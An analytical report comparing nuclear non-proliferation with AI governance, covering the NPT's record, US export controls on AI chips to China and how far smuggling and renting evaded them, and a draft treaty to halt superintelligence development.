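A supplier outside the treaty created a different problem. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home European designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT, used the designs in its weapons programme. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its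 way to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. Libya had also obtained a bomb design, but was still far from producing enough enriched uranium to use it.

North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT and then built a bomb. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 but later broke down, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a weapon in October 2006. By January 2026 it had about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* (2026).

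Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade while remaining a member of the NPT and insisting that its aims are civilian. The United States bombed some of its nuclear sites in June 2025, and American and Israeli airstrikes began a war in February 2026. As of May 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press report *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). That conference was the third NPT review in a row to end without agreement.

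### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was afraid that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless diplomacy succeeded. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991.

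Supporters of the NPT can point out that, of today's nine nuclear-armed states, only North Korea broke a promise under the treaty to get nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. Many members, including Germany and Japan, could have built a bomb. The treaty gave such countries some assurance that their neighbours weren't building one, which removed a reason to start. Inspections also made it harder to secretly turn a civilian programme into a military one.

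Sceptics reply that governments joined the treaty because they had already decided against the bomb. Germany and Japan had American protection. Taiwan and South Korea depended on it too, and American pressure stopped their weapons programmes. Sweden had worked towards a bomb but had largely lost interest by the time it joined. For most other countries, nuclear weapons were expensive and of little use. Kennedy was also warning about what might happen, so the gap between 20 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved.

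Nobody can test this, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the NPT. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and some of those works stress this limitation. But the two readings are compatible. An ally that wants to pressure a government has to know what that government is doing, and inspectors can supply part of that information. It seems likely that the treaty made the other causes more effective but could not have replaced them.

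That matters for AI because some of the other causes would be weaker. Training a frontier model is expensive, like building a bomb, but AI companies expect to earn the money back. Most governments are interested in the technology. American protection might still persuade some allies to accept a restriction, but it would not persuade China.

### Why the nuclear ban held better

The NPT deals with weapons that require a scarce and traceable material. Someone who has a small sample of a pathogen can grow more, but no one can do that with enriched uranium. This is probably the most important difference between the two treaties, because inspectors could count the nuclear material and exporters could refuse to supply it.

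Inspections alone exposed only part of the cheating. A war revealed the full Iraqi programme, intelligence services tracked down the Khan network, and two defectors did most to expose Biopreparat. Inspectors' clearest success was in North Korea. Even when inspectors find nothing, they may force a cheat to use slower or more expensive methods. Iraq, for example, had to build a separate programme rather than divert material from the one it had declared.

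The rewards for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also mattered, since a government that received reactors and fuel could lose that supply if it broke the rules. But supplying reactors carried a risk. India used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada in its 1974 nuclear test.

Warning time is useful only if somebody acts on it. North Korea tested its first weapon 14 years after the inspectors' first findings and nearly four years after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Other governments negotiated in that time but did not prevent the test. Libya, by contrast, gave up its programme before it had a weapon.

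The treaties differed in which countries they restricted as well as in their inspections, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of inspections. The Soviet Union had no need to cheat on the NPT, which allowed it to build nuclear weapons, and it shared an interest with the United States in keeping other countries from getting them. The biological treaty required both superpowers to disarm. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the biological treaty in this respect, because it would bind the countries most able to break it.

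Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, draw a related lesson from the Baruch Plan of 1946. This American proposal would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

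### Chips as the uranium of AI

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons depends largely on chips. Hatz describes how Sastry and colleagues (2024) apply the logic of uranium controls to computing hardware, because hardware is tangible and has a concentrated supply chain. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker finds several plausible similarities between the two verification problems. In both, inspectors would have to check governments and companies, protect sensitive information, track dual-use goods across a whole country, and outwit well-resourced opponents. According to Hatz, Baker is cautiously hopeful that inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled, if they focus on chips and prepare their methods in advance.

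Chips are harder to police than uranium in at least three ways. First, they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors can't find them. Second, uranium for a power station differs measurably from uranium for a bomb, but a company can use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Third, the amount of uranium a bomb needs is fixed by physics, while algorithmic progress keeps lowering the number of chips a model needs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and small projects gained as much as large ones, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years.

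The comparison is even weaker for software. Khan's customers bought designs and parts but still had to enrich uranium, which Libya failed to do. Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. A trained model is more like a pathogen in this respect, because one copy can be used to make any number of others. Nuclear history also suggests that relying on secrecy is risky. Soviet spies penetrated the wartime American bomb project, and Ord (2022), whom Hatz also covers, expects key ideas in AI to leak even from laboratories as well guarded as that project.

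Civilian demand is a political obstacle as well as a technical one. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies dominate AI and have millions of customers. In 2001 the United States rejected laboratory inspections partly to protect business secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to protect. Baker thought in 2023 that states were less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, but he thought the gap might shrink as the dangers became more pressing.

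Many writers have proposed an "IAEA for AI", and most of the analyses that Hatz reviews emphasise its limits. Critics point out that software is hard to monitor, that the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement, that AI develops quickly, and that governments have had no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Some proposals adopt the NPT's bargain rather than its inspections. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips from countries that stay out. This arrangement would give outsiders a reason to join, but it could also deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a long-standing complaint about the NPT.

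An AI agreement might also give its members less time to react to a withdrawal than the NPT does. The NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea needed years after leaving to produce a working bomb. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact could move faster. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, about 160,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days, so the NPT's notice period would give the other members roughly as long to react as the violation itself would take.

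## US export controls on AI chips to China, and how far they were evaded

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the only large attempt to limit AI development through hardware for which there are years of evidence. They are narrower than a ban on AI development, because Chinese companies may train any model they like if they can get the chips. China never agreed to the controls, so they are evidence of what a supplier can impose on another country, but not of how well countries would keep an agreement they had signed.

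### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Exporters of advanced chips must apply to it for a licence, and until 2026 it normally refused licences for China. The October 2022 rules, which BIS expanded a year later, were meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips.

The first version of the controls classified chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, weaker chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 BIS switched to a test based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop middlemen there from passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed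 another compliant chip, the H20.

In December 2024 BIS added controls aimed at China's own chip makers. According to the law firm Covington (2024), these covered more manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could buy. In May 2025, just as companies were due to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

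The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. It blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same computing power as an H100 but more memory, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS then replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about that level, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also caps the volume sold to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. BIS still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. In the three months to July 2026, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion,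 or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences, as they had since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring (2026)). Its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had put this requirement in doubt for a year, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries received in that time.

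On 16 November BIS released a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier worked example, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model.

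National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the other main terms. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must check that data centres know who owns their customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American. BIS will judge applications for data centres case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider. It is too early to tell how much rented computing the rule will stop.

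### Ways around the controls

Smuggling grew as fewer AI chips could be sold to China legally. Allen told a US House of Representatives committee in 2025 that he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that by early 2024 industry sources were telling him about large operations. In four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors describe much the same route, in which a front company buys the chips legally, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts 11 people charged and two guilty pleas.

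Chinese companies could also keep using chips they had bought before each rule took effect. Export controls apply to the sale of a chip, and the United States cannot recall A800s and H800s already running in China. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 ban. All of this was legal, but it weakened the controls.

Renting chips also appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips while Chinese companies rented time in data centres there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It now maintains that its rules have covered such rentals since 2023. Because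 BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, companies may have grounds to challenge the new rule in court.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the US government may have left chip rentals to Chinese companies unrestricted for so long because they let American officials see what those companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud firms, and allowed the government to threaten restrictions later. It adds that BIS has few tools against renting from data centres inside the United States, since selling chips to an American company for use at home is not an export. The November rule works through exports, so it probably does not prevent such rentals.

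Nobody has published a reliable count of rented chips. Cloud providers don't disclose the figure, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says they aren't known to share it with the government. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Before the new rule took effect, the institute expected remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

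Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, gets around the controls without moving any hardware. A Chinese developer that distills an American model still needs chips, but it avoids much of the experimentation that went into the original. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this. Chip controls can't prevent it, so the American companies have to find and block the accounts used for it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from copying.

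### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and cloud companies that buy large quantities and send some on. They took the size and number of orders from press investigations, then ran the model many times, varying every value they were unsure of. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered that data unreliable.

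*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology publication ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted from legal buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Adjusting this total down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000.

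The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The two years do not add up exactly to the total because each figure is a median.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

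The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Total smuggling would be eight times as high if known cases were 10% of it as it would be if they were 80%.

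Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual cases are harder to interpret. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had sent chips to China, and has since promised a full count (AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*). Press reports in November 2026 linked a wider network to chips worth $7.5 billion, but according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), the figure includes rented access and nobody has established how many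 chips physically reached China.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and puts the amount in recent court cases at less than half a percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That figure excludes undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is still only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but the same chips would make up about a third of China's total. Smuggling can therefore matter a great deal to China even if it is minor for Nvidia.

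### Enforcement and chips that report their location

BIS has had little money to enforce export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the agency's yearly enforcement budget was $55 million. CNAS recommended that Congress raise the agency's overall budget from $191 million to $313 million and reward people who report violations.

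CNAS also proposed that chips include a feature for verifying that they are not in China. BIS could make regular verification a condition of export licences, and if a chip stopped responding, investigators would know which exporter and buyer to question. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time its reply, which uses a secret key stored in the chip. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a nearby chip was not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A slow reply would be inconclusive, because networks are often slow.

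A timed check of a chip's location would be harder to fake than a paper record or a label. Allen describes smugglers who knew an inspection was coming and put copied serial numbers on other servers, to replace the ones they had already sent to China. To fool a timed check, they would have to extract the key from the chip or tamper with its software. Tom's Hardware reported that an Israeli security firm identified 32 banned chips on China Telecom's network through Nvidia's monitoring software, but could not tell where they physically were. Nvidia has said it is working on a tool for locating chips, but had not released it when the report was published.

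Location checks wouldn't find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have moved, unless the chips' owners installed the software. They also wouldn't reveal who is renting a chip in Malaysia or what they are running on it.

### How much computing power China has

Figures from Epoch AI imply that China had slightly under 2 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9%, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the share owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71%. Other figures for China vary, partly because some leave out smuggled chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 15%. None of these figures for China includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

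Nine percent is a small share but still a lot of computing power. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s. If a single developer controlled all of China's chips and could connect them, it could do about a dozen such runs at once, and the smuggled chips alone would be enough for four. In practice, the chips belong to many companies that also need them to serve customers.

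Chinese models trail American ones by much less than these shares might suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the only kind it looked at.

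A short lag is compatible with a large gap in computing power when the frontier moves fast. Suppose the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress makes each operation three times as useful. The leaders' effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A rival with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would be behind by

log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

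If algorithmic progress were 60-fold a year, the highest estimate given earlier, the lag would be about five months. Chinese developers have done somewhat better than this rough calculation predicts. Distillation may explain part of the difference, and these developers may also concentrate more of their chips on their best models.

### Whether the controls worked

The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building capable models. Business Standard reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, brought open-weight models closer to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But CNAS found that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had used Chinese chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never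 allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, these companies seriously evaded the controls, and their models are not evidence that Chinese developers could have managed without American hardware.

Defenders reply that the controls limited the scale of Chinese AI, and there is good evidence of a shortage of computing power. Smuggled chips sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could easily get enough legally. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was running out of servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to computing power is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and practical uses.

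The controls are not the only reason China has fewer AI chips than the United States. Chan also mentions a shortage of capital, and the Chinese government turned away H20s that the United States was willing to sell. China would probably have had fewer chips than the United States even without the controls, but how many fewer is unknown.

The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without putting any particular model out of reach for long. This helps limit how widely the Chinese army or economy can use AI. It helps much less with preventing superintelligence, because a single project could be enough to build it, and a government could give that project most of the country's chips. Higher prices wouldn't deter such a project either, since the chips for the 1,000-chip cluster would cost only about $68 million even at double the price.

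The lag also gives a rough idea of how much time a ban would gain if American developers stopped and Chinese developers refused to. At their recent pace, Chinese developers would match today's best American models within months. After that, they would probably progress more slowly, because they would no longer have better models to distil or newer American chips to smuggle.

### China's own chip industry

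Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to make its own chips, which American rules could not keep from Chinese developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Chan describes an aggressive Chinese drive to produce almost every part of the supply chain at home. By Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading supplier of Chinese computing power.

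The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, but they also make the chips harder to produce. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and the December 2024 rules restrict the memory and equipment it would need to make many more. Sales of American chips might not have changed Beijing's plans much. When the United States reopened H20 sales in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted them, which suggests it wants an independent supply even when American chips are available. Selling H200s may take some customers from Huawei, but it also gives Chinese developers more computing power. The United States could not take those chips back if it later wanted a halt to AI development.

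## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Export controls can be imposed on a country without its consent. A treaty needs that consent, but it can cover chips already sold and bind the United States too. Scher, Barnett and two colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign it soon, but they give enough figures to calculate what an evader could do.

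### What the draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the wording of the US bills. Since that test works only on a finished system, the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. These are the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
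| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of models older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at monitored sites |

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act and a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they don't expect models below it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. Models near the frontier in August 2025 used slightly more compute than the limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit. People could keep running those models,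 since nobody can recall weights that thousands of users have downloaded, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to show its code and data to inspectors in advance and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

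Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and could cap yearly production, to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving the coalition.

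An Executive Council would run the coalition. The Council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. In an emergency, a technical body under the Council could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it.

### What an evader could do with 16 chips

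Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier examples, the cluster performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

It would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% efficiency and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast. Either way, an evader could easily skip the approval process for medium-sized runs but would need years to complete a forbidden one.

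An evader could have a capable model without training one. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the largest open-weight models. The draft treaty limits future AI development but does little about the misuse of existing models.

Using 100 H100s would shorten the forbidden run to about 290 days, and using 1,000 would shorten it to 29 days. An appendix to the draft suggests registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The two-year limit is looser than the 120 days in the treaty text. On Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, each of the appendix's deadlines falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run begun on the first day, so if a government registers its chips late, such a run could already be finished.

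An evader might also spread the chips across many sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would hold as much computing power as the 1,000-chip cluster. Under the draft, chips that work on the same task count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be a violation, but it would be hard to notice. Distance slows training because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, and the draft would ban research into overcoming that problem.

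### How better algorithms erode the limits

The limits count operations, while the danger depends on what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will match one of today's 10^24 FLOP runs after

log 100 / log r years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, as estimated by Ho and colleagues (2024). The highest estimate Barnett collects in *The Closing Window* is 60-fold. The table adds two illustrative rates between these. Its last column shows how long it would be before 16 H100s could match Grok 4's training in a one-year run.

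| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^22 FLOP matches today's 10^24 | 16 H100s match Grok 4 in a one-year run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | after 4.2 years | after 7.1 years |
| 6-fold | after 2.6 years | after 4.4 years |
| 16-fold | after 1.7 years | after 2.8 years |
| 60-fold (Barnett's highest) | after 1.1 years | after 1.9 years |

The last column probably overstates the danger of small clusters. Most of the measured gains in efficiency may depend on training at a large scale, in which case a hidden cluster would benefit much less. The first column has the same weakness, though over a smaller range.

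The draft's threshold has already loosened in effect, because training has become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP from August 2025, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The coalition could lower the thresholds to compensate, but it would also have to lower the number of chips it left unmonitored. At the same rate, that limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years.

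Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher and colleagues worry most about jumps like this, because a steady decline would give the coalition time to adjust. They also worry that someone might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less hardware.

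### Restricting research

For these reasons, the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Governments would forbid or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to make chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing diseases, if their work didn't advance general abilities. Officials would often struggle to draw that line, since a method that helps a medical model learn from less data might also help a language model.

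The plan depends on having few people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to prohibited research. Each government would also punish violations at home.

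US nuclear law offers a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether the US Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, The Progressive, to stop it from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would be harder to keep secret, because companies and universities have published many of its methods and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

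A research ban could still delay progress even if some people evaded it. If it cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold erosion in the table would take 11 years instead of four. The limits on hardware would help too, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Only very tight caps are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but 16 chips is a tight cap. The hardest case would still be a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies might miss them.

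AI systems that do research themselves would be a more serious problem. The draft lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, they didn't clearly seem able to contribute much towards superintelligence. If permitted models can do so, interviewing a few thousand people would not be enough, and inspectors would have to check what users ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues say this would be much more intrusive and might be impossible. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have since called for tools to control automated AI development, so at least some people close to the work think AI systems will soon be able to do this research.

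### States that stay out or break the rules

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would reach today's frontier in a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision. Most governments would probably lose less by giving up frontier training than by being cut off from modern electronics.

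If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets and refuse visas to its citizens. The draft would also let a member, as a last resort, sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

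Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments will use force against a weapons programme, but the results are less encouraging. Iran went on to enrich uranium to near weapons grade after Stuxnet, and inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites 11 months after the airstrikes. Attacking a Russian or Chinese data centre would also be far more dangerous, because both countries, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

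The rules are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Council, so either country could block one on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by having each of the two gather its own intelligence on the other and by letting any member use force without the Council's prior approval. In a serious dispute between them, the treaty would provide more information and an agreed definition of cheating, but enforcement would still depend on what each was willing to risk.

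Members would keep their chips, so one that openly broke the treaty could move quickly. A data centre large enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry. They rejected this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that inspectors would notice a breakout and governments would act. North Korea's bomb is a reason to doubt that governments would act, because other governments had years of warning and failed to prevent it.

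For governments that want more protection, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. This would deal with breakout directly. But either government could then cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, and it is hard to imagine an army relying on chips that its main opponent could turn off.

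### Political will and state power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would want one, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. That argument won't persuade a leader who expects to control a superintelligence, and who may worry more that the other side will build one first.

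Scher and colleagues also propose building up to the treaty in stages. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and secure lines of communication, then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. Arms control has often developed this way. But each preparatory stage takes time, and Scher and colleagues argue that delay will make a halt harder as chips spread and algorithms improve.

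Other critics fear that a ban would give governments too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the book's website answers this objection in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*. The page argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would not lead to totalitarianism. A ban today, it argues, could focus on large data centres and leave ordinary people alone. If chips and algorithms keep improving for ten years, developers might be able to do meaningful work on a laptop, and enforcing a ban would require much more surveillance.

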